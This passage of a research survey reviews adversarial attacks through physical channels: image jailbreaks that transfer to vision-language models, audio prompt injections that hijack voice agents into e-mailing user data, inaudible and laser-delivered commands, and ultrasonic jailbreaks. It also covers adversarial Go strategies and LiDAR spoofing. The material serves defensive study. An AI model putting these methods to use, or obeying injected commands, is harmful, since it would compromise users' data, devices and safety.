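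None of the three studies tested the newest models, which resist typed prompt injections much better than older models do and may resist written signs better too. All three studies used printed or displayed text, so they don't show how much untidy handwriting would weaken the attacks.

### Can altered pixels survive a camera?

In early experiments with altered pixels, researchers fed the image file directly to a model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, asked what would happen if the model received the picture through a camera.

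Researchers altered photographs to fool the image classifier Inception, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They had full access to the classifier but did nothing to help the alterations survive printing. Each test began with 102 randomly chosen pictures, but a few were excluded because software could not locate them on the page.

They compared three ways of altering a picture. The "fast" method changes every number in the image once, by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. The "least likely" method also takes small steps, but toward the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. The table shows the results for the largest alteration, 16 levels on the 256-level brightness scale.

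| Method | Misread as a file | Misread after printing and photographing | Unaltered pictures misread after printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 64% | 64% | 20% |
| Basic iterative | 72% | 51% | 27% |
| Least likely | 99% | 40% | 29% |

The simplest attack method survived printing best. The least-likely-class method fooled the classifier almost every time when images were supplied as files, but once they were printed and photographed, it raised the error rate only 11 percentage points above the rate for unaltered photographed prints. Its alterations depended on exact relationships between pixels, which printing and photographing disturbed. Blur, noise and JPEG compression also defeated many attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect.

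Even the fast method did poorly through the camera when the alteration was faint. With an alteration of two brightness steps, the classifier misread 45% of altered pictures, compared with 34% of unaltered ones. In the experiments on image size, far smaller changes could fool a network that received the file directly, so a camera removes much of the precision that a high-resolution image gives an attacker.

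Later attackers used larger, more visible changes. Kurakin and colleagues mention contemporary work that fooled face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames. The attacker could alter only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as needed. Stickers and patches apply the same idea to other objects. They look different from the surface they cover, but a bold pattern is more likely to still work when the lighting or distance changes. A person can attach one without electronics, but designing the pattern takes a computer and reproducing it usually takes a printer.

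### Stickers on road signs

Road signs became a popular target for these attacks. In a hiding attack, a sticker keeps a car from detecting a real sign. In an appearing attack, a printed poster makes it detect a sign that isn't there. Most researchers tested their attacks on academic models, but for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested them on cars that people can buy.

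The researchers borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two could detect stop signs and three could detect speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers recreated three published hiding attacks and designed a version of each for each of two openly available detectors, which made 30 combinations. They drove toward each altered sign three times, on a sunny rooftop at up to 5 miles per hour.

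Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, both targeting stop signs and tested on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks designed on one model and tried on another. One of the three attacks had worked on a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in this test.

The researchers think one reason may be that many cars store the signs they detect. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work continuously, because the car stores the sign if it detects it even once.

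Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability p. If the chances were independent, the probabilities of overall success would be

hiding attack: pⁿ

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 independent camera images, a sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time would hide it in all of them only 12% of the time. A poster that produces a false detection 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of producing at least one. Successive images are not independent, but more images still make hiding a sign harder and causing a false detection easier. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

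Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The car that didn't remember signs still resisted every attack, and the only car that an attack fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the detectors used to design the stickers probably mattered too. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. The low success rate also applies only to attacks that hide signs, because the researchers didn't try to make the cars detect false ones.

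The attackers had never tested their stickers on the target cars. Someone who owned the same model could keep adjusting a sticker until it worked, and the two successes show that a sticker can work every time. The study also didn't cover attacks on the sensors themselves, such as laser attacks.

### Does a jailbreak image work on other models?

An attacker who can upload image files bypasses the camera but may still lack access to the target model's internals. They can design the image using an open model and hope it also works on the target, as gibberish text strings sometimes did.

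In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) searched for images that would make models answer harmful requests, using more than 40 open models. Every search succeeded on the model it targeted, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the target. Designing one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking a single model, and the image jailbroke all eight but no others.

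Attacks did transfer between near-copies. When two models started out identical and differed only in some added training data, an attack on the first raised the share of harmful and useful answers on the second from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the first. Attacking eight models closely related to a target worked nearly as well as attacking the target itself. A company that slightly modifies a public model therefore can't count on poor transfer to protect it.

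Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may transfer poorly between models because images give the attacker too much freedom. A gibberish string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries about 350 bits, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels carries about 6.3 million. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that exploits the quirks of a particular model. If this is right, a channel that carries more information makes an attack easier to find but less likely to work on other models.

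Lin, Paren and colleagues still found in *FORCE* (September 2025) that image jailbreaks transferred very poorly to closed models. They reported that small changes in a model's parameters were enough to break the attacks, and proposed a way to find more robust ones.

Cui and colleagues made more progress in February 2026 by restricting their search. They favored smooth images and required the pattern to keep working when it was moved, rotated or resized. They also accepted any answer with the right meaning, not just exact words. A single image designed on one open model raised the average success rate on five others from 6% to 52% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three small commercial models gave harmful answers 32% of the time, up from 20% without an attack. The method also changed the wording of the requests, so the image may not account for all the increase.

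Much of the improvement came from the restrictions on the image. Without them, the attack remained strong on the model used to design it but transferred much less well to other models. The restricted images also began to contain shapes that resembled letters, which made them somewhat similar to attacks a person can write by hand. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text during training.

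By October 2026, image attacks had also improved against larger commercial models. The attack in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had a higher success rate than FigStep, by about 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers don't need access to the target's internals, but they do need its responses to other jailbreak images. They use those responses to train two small models, which predict whether the target will answer and whether its answer will be harmful. These predictions then guide the attack's search. Quickly blocking suspicious accounts could make the responses harder to collect.

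Blocking known jailbreak images would help much less. Zhang and colleagues took two images that both jailbroke an open model and gradually changed one into the other. When they blended the two directly, only 12 of the 21 images along the way worked, but they also found a curved path on which all 21 worked. An attacker who finds two working images can therefore produce many more, and a filter that recognizes only the originals would miss them.

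Someone who can only write on a page cannot carry out either attack. Cui and colleagues trained their image to withstand some of the changes a camera introduces, so it might survive printing better than the fine alterations of 2016, but they tested it only as a digital file.

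## Can an attacker limited to gestures, movements or legal moves still succeed?

An attacker who can only make legal moves can still succeed. The clearest case is the board game Go, where people have beaten programs that normally play far better than any human by using a strategy that a computer discovered. Attacks on gesture recognition and on typing by brain signals have also worked, but mostly by altering recordings, and a person moving in front of a sensor has much less control over the input than someone editing a file.

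### Winning by lying down

A pedestrian can walk, wave or lie down in front of a self-driving car, but can't edit the pixels its camera records. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) whether an attacker with so little control could still make an AI system fail. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, and an adversarial policy chooses actions that make another system perform badly.

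Gleave and colleagues used simulated games between two humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, practicing against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error, using less than 3% as many practice steps as the runner had. The training process had access to the runner's actions but not its internals.

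The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, so the attack had worked through what the runner could observe. However, blinding also made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, raising its losses from 47% to 78% of games.

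Blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so odd behavior alone was not enough. The trained blockers must have learned particular postures that worked.

Restricting the attacker's movements helped somewhat. In a sumo game, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. With four-legged robots, the attacker controlled 15 of the numbers that its opponent observed, compared with 24 for humanoids, and won much less often. That fits the finding that smaller images are harder to attack, though four-legged robots may also be harder to knock over.

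Training the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. Repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced another blocker that won at least as often as the first. This one had to trip the runner physically, which suggests the retraining had removed some of the runner's confusion.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so a more capable system might have resisted the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program.

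In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player can place a stone on one of up to 361 points or pass, so each turn offers at most 362 options, or about 8.5 bits, roughly half as much information as a typed token.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. It also examines how the game might continue after each promising move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

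Researchers trained an attacking program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not inspect the network's internals. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass.

The first attack created positions in which KataGo passed too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and it won because the scoring rules for computer Go gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

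The researchers stopped the attack with a simple rule that prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo's ordinary play remained about as strong as before.

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the version with the passing rule, and this attacker found a different weakness. In this "cyclic" attack, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

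| KataGo's setting | Positions examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defense. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, yet human amateurs can beat it. It wins only by exploiting KataGo's particular blind spot.

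The small number of options per turn did not protect KataGo, because the attacker's choices accumulate over a long game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any training to cover. A short list of options can even make an attacker's search easier. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack on models that generate moves in a game. On each turn, the attacker plays the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. This search is possible because an attacker can compare every legal move, whereas there are far too many possible images to compare.

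### A machine finds it, a person plays it

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Playing online under normal conditions, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which is so large that a human professional who received it would almost never lose.

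Results are very different in ordinary play, without the cyclic attack. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start (Guancha, *With a Two-Stone Handicap, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI*, 2026). He won the last game by avoiding fights and securing territory. According to Cheon Byeong-hyeok's *Shin Jin-seo, Representing Humanity, Overcomes AI with Two Stones* (2026), Shin was the first professional to win an official game against KataGo. The cyclic attack is clearly worth many stones, but the matches involved different versions of KataGo, so they don't show exactly how many.

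People may also be better than the attacking program at adapting the strategy to new opponents. Without further training, the program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. The human expert beat Leela Zero while it examined 100,000 positions per move, and other people have since used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues don't report how often these human attempts succeeded, so they can't be compared directly with the program's results.

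KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practiced with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their program did. Once the program had found the cyclic attack, a person could carry it out through a channel that accepts only legal moves. A person can learn this attack because it is an idea they can understand, unlike an attack that depends on thousands of exact pixel values.

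The strategy has become well known among Go players. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to the Go program AlphaGo, described a similar one in a livestream, according to Sanyan Caijing's *Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI* (2026). Ke said that people had learned from weak programs how to beat strong ones by "playing dumb", and could win even after giving away nine stones. His remark wasn't a test, so it doesn't establish which current programs are still vulnerable.

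### Can training remove the weakness?

Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust AI system. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the attacker has few options per turn, the programs already play far better than people, and even a novice can quickly learn to avoid the cyclic trap. They tested three defenses by training new attackers against each one.

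KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defense in December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Versions trained this way defended well against the original attacker. However, Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions that had more of this defensive training.

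For the second defense, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third defense used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

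| Defense | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for 512 positions and those for larger searches involve different attackers. The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Most of the other reliable attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. These variations look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to avoid, but training KataGo against some of them did not protect it from others. A human expert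 could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

Retraining made attacks harder, but it delayed attackers rather than stopping them. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% of the computation that went into training the defended program. At 4,096 positions per move, it won only 4%, even after much more training.

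Tseng and colleagues think these programs' vulnerability may come partly from how they learn. A program that practices only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would create. They suggest practicing against a much wider range of attacks, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. In their experiments, all the attackers trained against programs that were not being updated. Their experiments ended in 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions of KataGo.

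### Could a person perform an altered gesture?

An attack designed by a machine is harder for a person to carry out with gestures than with Go moves. A person can copy a gesture only approximately, whereas a stone on a given point is the same move no matter who places it.

Many systems that recognize movement first reduce a person to a skeleton, which is the set of joint positions found in a video or depth recording. A classifier then uses those positions over time to label the action as, say, waving or falling. This discards the person's clothes and the background, but a system that tracks 25 joints in three dimensions, 30 times a second, still produces 2,250 numbers every second. An attacker who can edit the data can change each number separately, but one who can only move their body can't, because moving an elbow also moves the wrist and hand.

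*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) proposes three conditions that an altered movement must meet if a person is to reproduce it without anyone noticing the change. Bone lengths must stay roughly the same, joint angles may change only slightly, and the movement must not be too fast. It reports that attacks can work under these conditions.

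These limits rule out impossible bodies, but they don't guarantee that a person can perform the movement on purpose. Keeping the changes small may make the movement harder to perform, since the attacker would have to control several joints precisely and at the right moments. Ordinary errors in joint tracking could also be as large as these small changes.

Other research focuses on whether viewers notice the alteration. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports successful attacks on several types of network, using three motion datasets. The attack kept the speed and rhythm of each altered movement close to the original, and the study used human viewers to test whether the change was noticeable. Shum (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argues that earlier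 attacks add noise that makes movements look unnatural, and presents one that avoids this, tested on two datasets. A natural-looking movement is probably easier to perform than a jittery one, but fooling a classifier with altered motion data doesn't show that a person could do the same in front of a camera.

An attacker doesn't need subtle movements if no person is watching. The simulated blocker won by lying on the floor, and a person might likewise find an odd posture that a classifier misreads. Such a posture would be much easier to repeat than a slight change in the angle of several joints. But the blocker's success doesn't prove that a person could do this, because a computer controlled the blocker's joints directly and could practice for millions of steps.

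Results for skeletons are also weak evidence about devices that detect gestures from reflected radio waves or electrical activity in the muscles. Each type of sensor registers different details of a movement, so a variation that one does not detect may strongly affect another.

The evidence is thinnest for gestures and sign language as input to current multimodal models, which combine language with images or video. An action classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can at worst make it choose the wrong one. Sign languages are full languages, so an attacker could sign the same stories and false claims of authority that work in speech and writing to a model that understood sign language well. They would probably work there too, but this is a guess based on the other channels. A model that understood signing poorly might be harder to attack, just as poor reading seems to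 have protected some models from written signs.

### A slow speller with a fast signal

Brain–computer spellers restrict the user much more than a gesture system does. They let people type without moving and mainly serve people with severe paralysis. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and software works out which character the user is looking at.

In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of speller. In a P300 speller, the rows and columns of a grid of 36 characters light up one at a time. The brain produces a characteristic response, the P300, shortly after the row or column containing the user's character lights up. The software finds the row and column with the strongest responses and types the character where they cross. An SSVEP speller makes each of 40 characters flicker at its own frequency and looks for the matching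 frequency in the brain signal.

Typing one character with the P300 speller takes 31.5 seconds when each row and column lights up 15 times, and the user conveys only about 8 bits per minute. But the equipment records 64 channels 240 times a second, or about 484,000 measurements per character. An attacker who can alter the signal can change all of these measurements, including the majority that the user can hardly control.

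Zhang and colleagues used each user's earlier recordings to prepare a faint pattern, which they added to new recordings. The pattern was designed to make the speller output a character of the attacker's choice, whatever the user wanted to type. The table gives the results for the two people in the main P300 dataset, with the first person's figure first.

| Times each row and column lit up | User's accuracy before the attack | User's accuracy during the attack | Attacker's success rate |
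|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64%, 79% | 7%, 11% | 83%, 71% |
| 10 | 85%, 91% | 5%, 6% | 90%, 86% |
| 15 | 91%, 93% | 4%, 5% | 95%, 91% |

Slowing the speller down made it more accurate for the user but the attack more reliable too, because each repetition gave the attacker another chance to add the pattern. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. At 15 repetitions, the pattern's typical size was about 9% of the first person's signal and 5% of the second's during the altered periods, and it was barely visible on a graph.

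For the SSVEP speller, the researchers tested the eight most accurate of its 35 users. The attack succeeded at least 75% of the time for six of them, and essentially always for three of those six. For the other two, it succeeded 58% and 17% of the time.

In these attacks, an outsider interferes with the signal and the user is the victim, so they don't show that someone could fool a speller by thinking in an unusual way. The researchers altered recordings, not live signals from someone typing. A real attacker would need a way to interfere with the signal, plus earlier recordings from the same user or, perhaps, from similar users.

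The P300 attack quickly became less effective if the pattern was added late, so hiding exactly when the rows and columns light up might help protect the user. The SSVEP attack tolerated delays fairly well.

A user would usually see the wrong characters appear on the screen and could stop typing. But stopping is also dangerous for someone who has no other way to communicate, because doctors might conclude that the person can no longer communicate.

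## What changes when a machine, not a person, feeds the sensor?

An attacker who puts a machine in front of a sensor can send it signals that no human body can make. Researchers have given voice assistants commands that nobody in the room could hear, operated a smart speaker with a laser from another building, and removed a pedestrian from a car's laser sensor data. Designers can try to check that a living person is present or that several sensors agree. These checks catch many known attacks, but attackers have already bypassed some of the checks.

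A sensor responds to physical energy, whatever produces it. In a phone's microphone, sound bends a thin membrane, and a circuit turns the movement into a voltage. Anything else that produces the same voltage also registers as sound. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar weakness in medical infusion pumps, where light caused false readings in the sensor that counts drops of medicine. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that disrupts the laser sensors on self-driving cars, even though those sensors undergo strict testing for it.

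### Instructions hidden in a recording

A machine can make small changes to an ordinary recording that a person could never make by speaking. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tests attacks that use such changes. The attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change the user's request, which might be to transcribe a meeting or identify a song.

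The attack, called AudioHijack, searches for changes that make the model write out the attacker's instruction in its reply. The model then acts on the instruction as if the user had given it. The changes sound like the natural echo of a room to a listener.

Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the changes to a recording have to work with many different requests. On one model, recordings prepared for a single request worked with other requests only 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. Recordings prepared for many requests worked more than 77% of the time. The changes seem to work by shifting the model's attention from the user's request to the altered recording.

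The researchers tested 13 audio-language models and six kinds of misbehavior. Average success rates were between 79% and 96% on requests that had not been used in the search. The attack was weaker when the altered passage was a small part of a long recording. On one small model, success fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Altering a longer passage of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%.

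They then attacked three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The agents carried out actions the user hadn't requested, including making sensitive web searches, downloading files from the attacker's site and e-mailing the user's information. The table gives success rates for four of the six goals.

| Attacker's goal | Phi-4 Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
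| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures show how often a working attack carries over to a commercial agent. For each goal, the researchers chose 50 altered recordings that had already succeeded on an open model. For the first two agents, this was an open version of the same model. For Voxtral Small, they used recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The lower figures for Voxtral Small suggest that even a fairly closely related model is harder to attack, and the researchers say that transfer between unrelated model families remains weak.

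AudioHijack therefore threatens mainly companies that use an open model or something close to it. The researchers sent the recordings to the agents as files and did not test phones or smart speakers. The attack also targets models that take sound directly. If a system transcribed the recording first and passed only the words to the model, the attacker would have to make the transcription program write the instruction, which is a different task.

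### From a file to a room

A file reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. Sound played in a room arrives at an unpredictable moment, mixes with other noise, and loses some detail in the loudspeaker and the microphone. People designing attacks on older speech recognizers had run into this problem by 2019, and they responded by simulating the room while they searched for a sound that worked.

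In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model whose internals they could inspect. They searched for short noises that would make the model output a chosen phrase, such as a request to delete calendar events. The noises worked every time when given to the model as files. The researchers then played a noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. The success rate for these recordings was zero when the search included no simulated distortion, and 100% when it included all three kinds they tried.

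That figure comes from a narrow test with one model, one laptop and one phone. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote the chosen phrase. It didn't activate an assistant or make one delete anything. Still, the result shows that a room's distortion protects a system only from attackers who haven't prepared for it.

A second attack was meant to spoil other people's use of an assistant. The researchers mixed a designed noise with recordings of people reading aloud and asked the model for a transcript. They counted the attack as successful if the model was less certain of its transcript than for 99% of clean recordings. The designed noise succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 17% for random noise with the same maximum amplitude. In one case, the model transcribed "Colonel Kenton writes wisely" as a complaint about a member of parliament.

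The designed noise also made transcripts worse when the researchers played it through the air alongside 25 speech recordings. Telling the model to ignore background noise helped only slightly. Since the noise doesn't depend on what the user says, one loudspeaker in a public place could in principle disrupt every nearby assistant that uses the same model. Simple processing, such as audio compression, stopped the recorded version of the first attack, but Sadasivan and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to it.

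### Speech that people can't hear

People nearby might notice a strange noise, but not one too high for them to hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) used such sounds to give commands to Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The commands started a video call on one phone, switched another to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system in an Audi.

The attack works because microphones don't reproduce sound perfectly. If S is the incoming signal, the microphone's output is roughly

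output = k₁ · S + k₂ · S² + …

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for that microphone. The first term is a faithful copy of the sound. The second is usually too small to matter, but squaring a signal that contains two tones creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. That difference can fall within the range of speech even when both original tones are too high to hear. An attacker can use this effect to make a spoken command appear inside the microphone although nobody spoke it in the room.

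Since the command appears before any software receives the signal, transcription doesn't remove it. The transcript simply contains the attacker's words.

The main limitation of the early attacks was distance. They worked from 2 to 175 centimeters away, according to Sugawara and colleagues. Playing the signal more loudly didn't solve this, because loudspeakers also distort sound, which makes the command audible. Later work extended the range to about 7.6 meters in open space, though windows and other barriers shortened it.

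*Sirens' Whisper*, from March 2026, goes further by delivering whole jailbreak prompts from ordinary loudspeakers. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals. Commercial models answered up to 94% of the harmful requests. In tests on Grok 4, that rate barely changed with distance, from 78% at 1 meter to 76% at 4 meters. It was still 70% when the loudspeaker was at a right angle to the microphone, and at least 72% with background noise.

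Thirty-two volunteers listened to background sounds with and without the hidden signal and tried to tell them apart. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time in the five settings, about the same as guessing.

The jailbreak depended mostly on its wording. When the researchers removed the structured text around the harmful request, the success rate on Grok 4 fell from 78% to 18%. Gibberish strings also did poorly, because speech recognition often got more than three-quarters of their words wrong. Speech therefore still hinders attacks that need exact characters, even when a machine generates the audio.

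An attacker gains little from making a stranger's phone answer a forbidden question. The greater danger is probably that the attacker could use the same hidden route to send instructions to an assistant that can access the owner's messages or money.

### Commands carried by light

Microphones also respond to light. Sugawara and colleagues pointed a laser at a microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recording of speech. The microphone's output resembled the recording. They used this method to control devices running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal.

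The cause is still partly uncertain. In a later poster, the *Light Commands* team attributes the response to both photoelectric effects, in which light directly disturbs the electronics, and photoacoustic effects, in which flickering light heats a material and makes it vibrate. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, think the photoacoustic effect is the main cause. If light can also make other parts of the device vibrate, shading the membrane may not be enough to prevent the attack.

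Attacks using light work from much farther away than attacks using inaudible sound. Sugawara and colleagues controlled devices from 110 meters, the longest distance they could safely test. In a more realistic trial, they aimed the light from a bell tower at a smart speaker by a fourth-floor window 75 meters away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window on a windy night.

Many of the devices did little to check who was speaking. The researchers could open a garage door, buy goods at the owner's expense, and unlock a Tesla linked to the owner's account. Some actions required a spoken PIN, but one smart lock allowed unlimited guesses. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so a program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours. Alexa's own PIN system allowed only three wrong guesses before the user had to use a phone app.

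The attack has practical limits. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and must aim carefully. Phones are harder targets than smart speakers because they move around and need a stronger beam. Owners may also notice the device's lights come on or hear it reply. Thick fabric over the microphone may stop the beam, though the researchers didn't test this thoroughly.

### Missing pedestrians and walls that aren't there

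Many self-driving cars use LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse comes back after time t, the object that reflected it is at a distance of

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. The sensor can't easily tell its own returning pulse from one that an attacker sends. A false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real one makes an object appear 1.5 meters closer.

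Sending false pulses isn't always enough to fool the car's software. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), attackers who injected false returns without tailoring them to the software never made Baidu's Apollo driving system detect an obstacle. A real vehicle reflects many more pulses over a wider angle than the attackers could imitate.

Early LiDAR attacks also took place at short range, on targets standing still or barely moving. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that could track a car moving at 60 kilometers per hour from 110 meters away. A person drove the car while the researchers checked whether detection software could find a pedestrian in the LiDAR data.

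The researchers' main attack floods the sensor with pulses so that real objects disappear among random points. At 60 kilometers per hour, it hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 meters away. They take 20 meters as the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's or computer's reaction time. The attack must work for about three seconds to hide a pedestrian while the car approaches from 70 meters away to 20.

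Some newer sensors use pulse fingerprinting, which encodes a pattern in their pulses and rejects returns that don't match. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to such a sensor and hid the pedestrian every time at 40 to 60 meters. At 20 to 30 meters, the success rate was 50%. But the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the adapted attack had any effect there.

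They also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with the open-source system Autoware. It normally stopped about 7 meters before an inflatable car, but during the attack it drove into the car at low speed. In another test, false returns simulated a wall, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. As with altered road signs, a false object can cause trouble even if it appears only briefly.

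The experiments assumed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height, and the equipment was expensive. Robotaxi companies may have private countermeasures that the researchers couldn't test.

An attacker can also mislead a car about its own position. Some cars find their position by matching LiDAR scans to a detailed map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests on real vehicles in which false returns caused position errors of more than 4.2 meters, wider than a typical lane, with each of three popular matching methods. Such attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where many distinctive surfaces help the software find its position. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made the attacks more effective there by changing the false returns over time.

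### Can software detect a machine?

The 2023 survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* describes EarArray, a detector that compares the sound at several microphones. Ultrasound fades faster with distance than speech does, so it produces a different pattern across the microphones. EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy and the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. It needs a device with several microphones, and these figures don't show how well it would detect attacks designed to fool it.

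Other detectors look for traces of inaudible sound in a single recording. *Sirens' Whisper* explains why this is unreliable on ordinary devices. Two of the three devices in its tests filtered out very high sounds after the microphone had converted them into speech, which erased the evidence of the attack but kept the command. Only the third device, a phone, preserved enough of the original signal for such a detector to work in principle.

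A detector can also give attackers a way to stop someone from using their assistant. *SUAD* (2025) notes that a system may turn off the microphone after it detects an attack. An attacker could then trigger the detector on purpose.

The AudioHijack researchers tried several ways to catch altered recordings. Warning a model with written examples of such attacks cut the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most attack goals. They also had the model check whether its answer fitted the user's request, which caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of ordinary recordings. Another method hid part of the recording from the model and measured how much its output changed. When they set the detection threshold so that the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal, each rate was 21% to 36%, depending on how much of the recording they hid.

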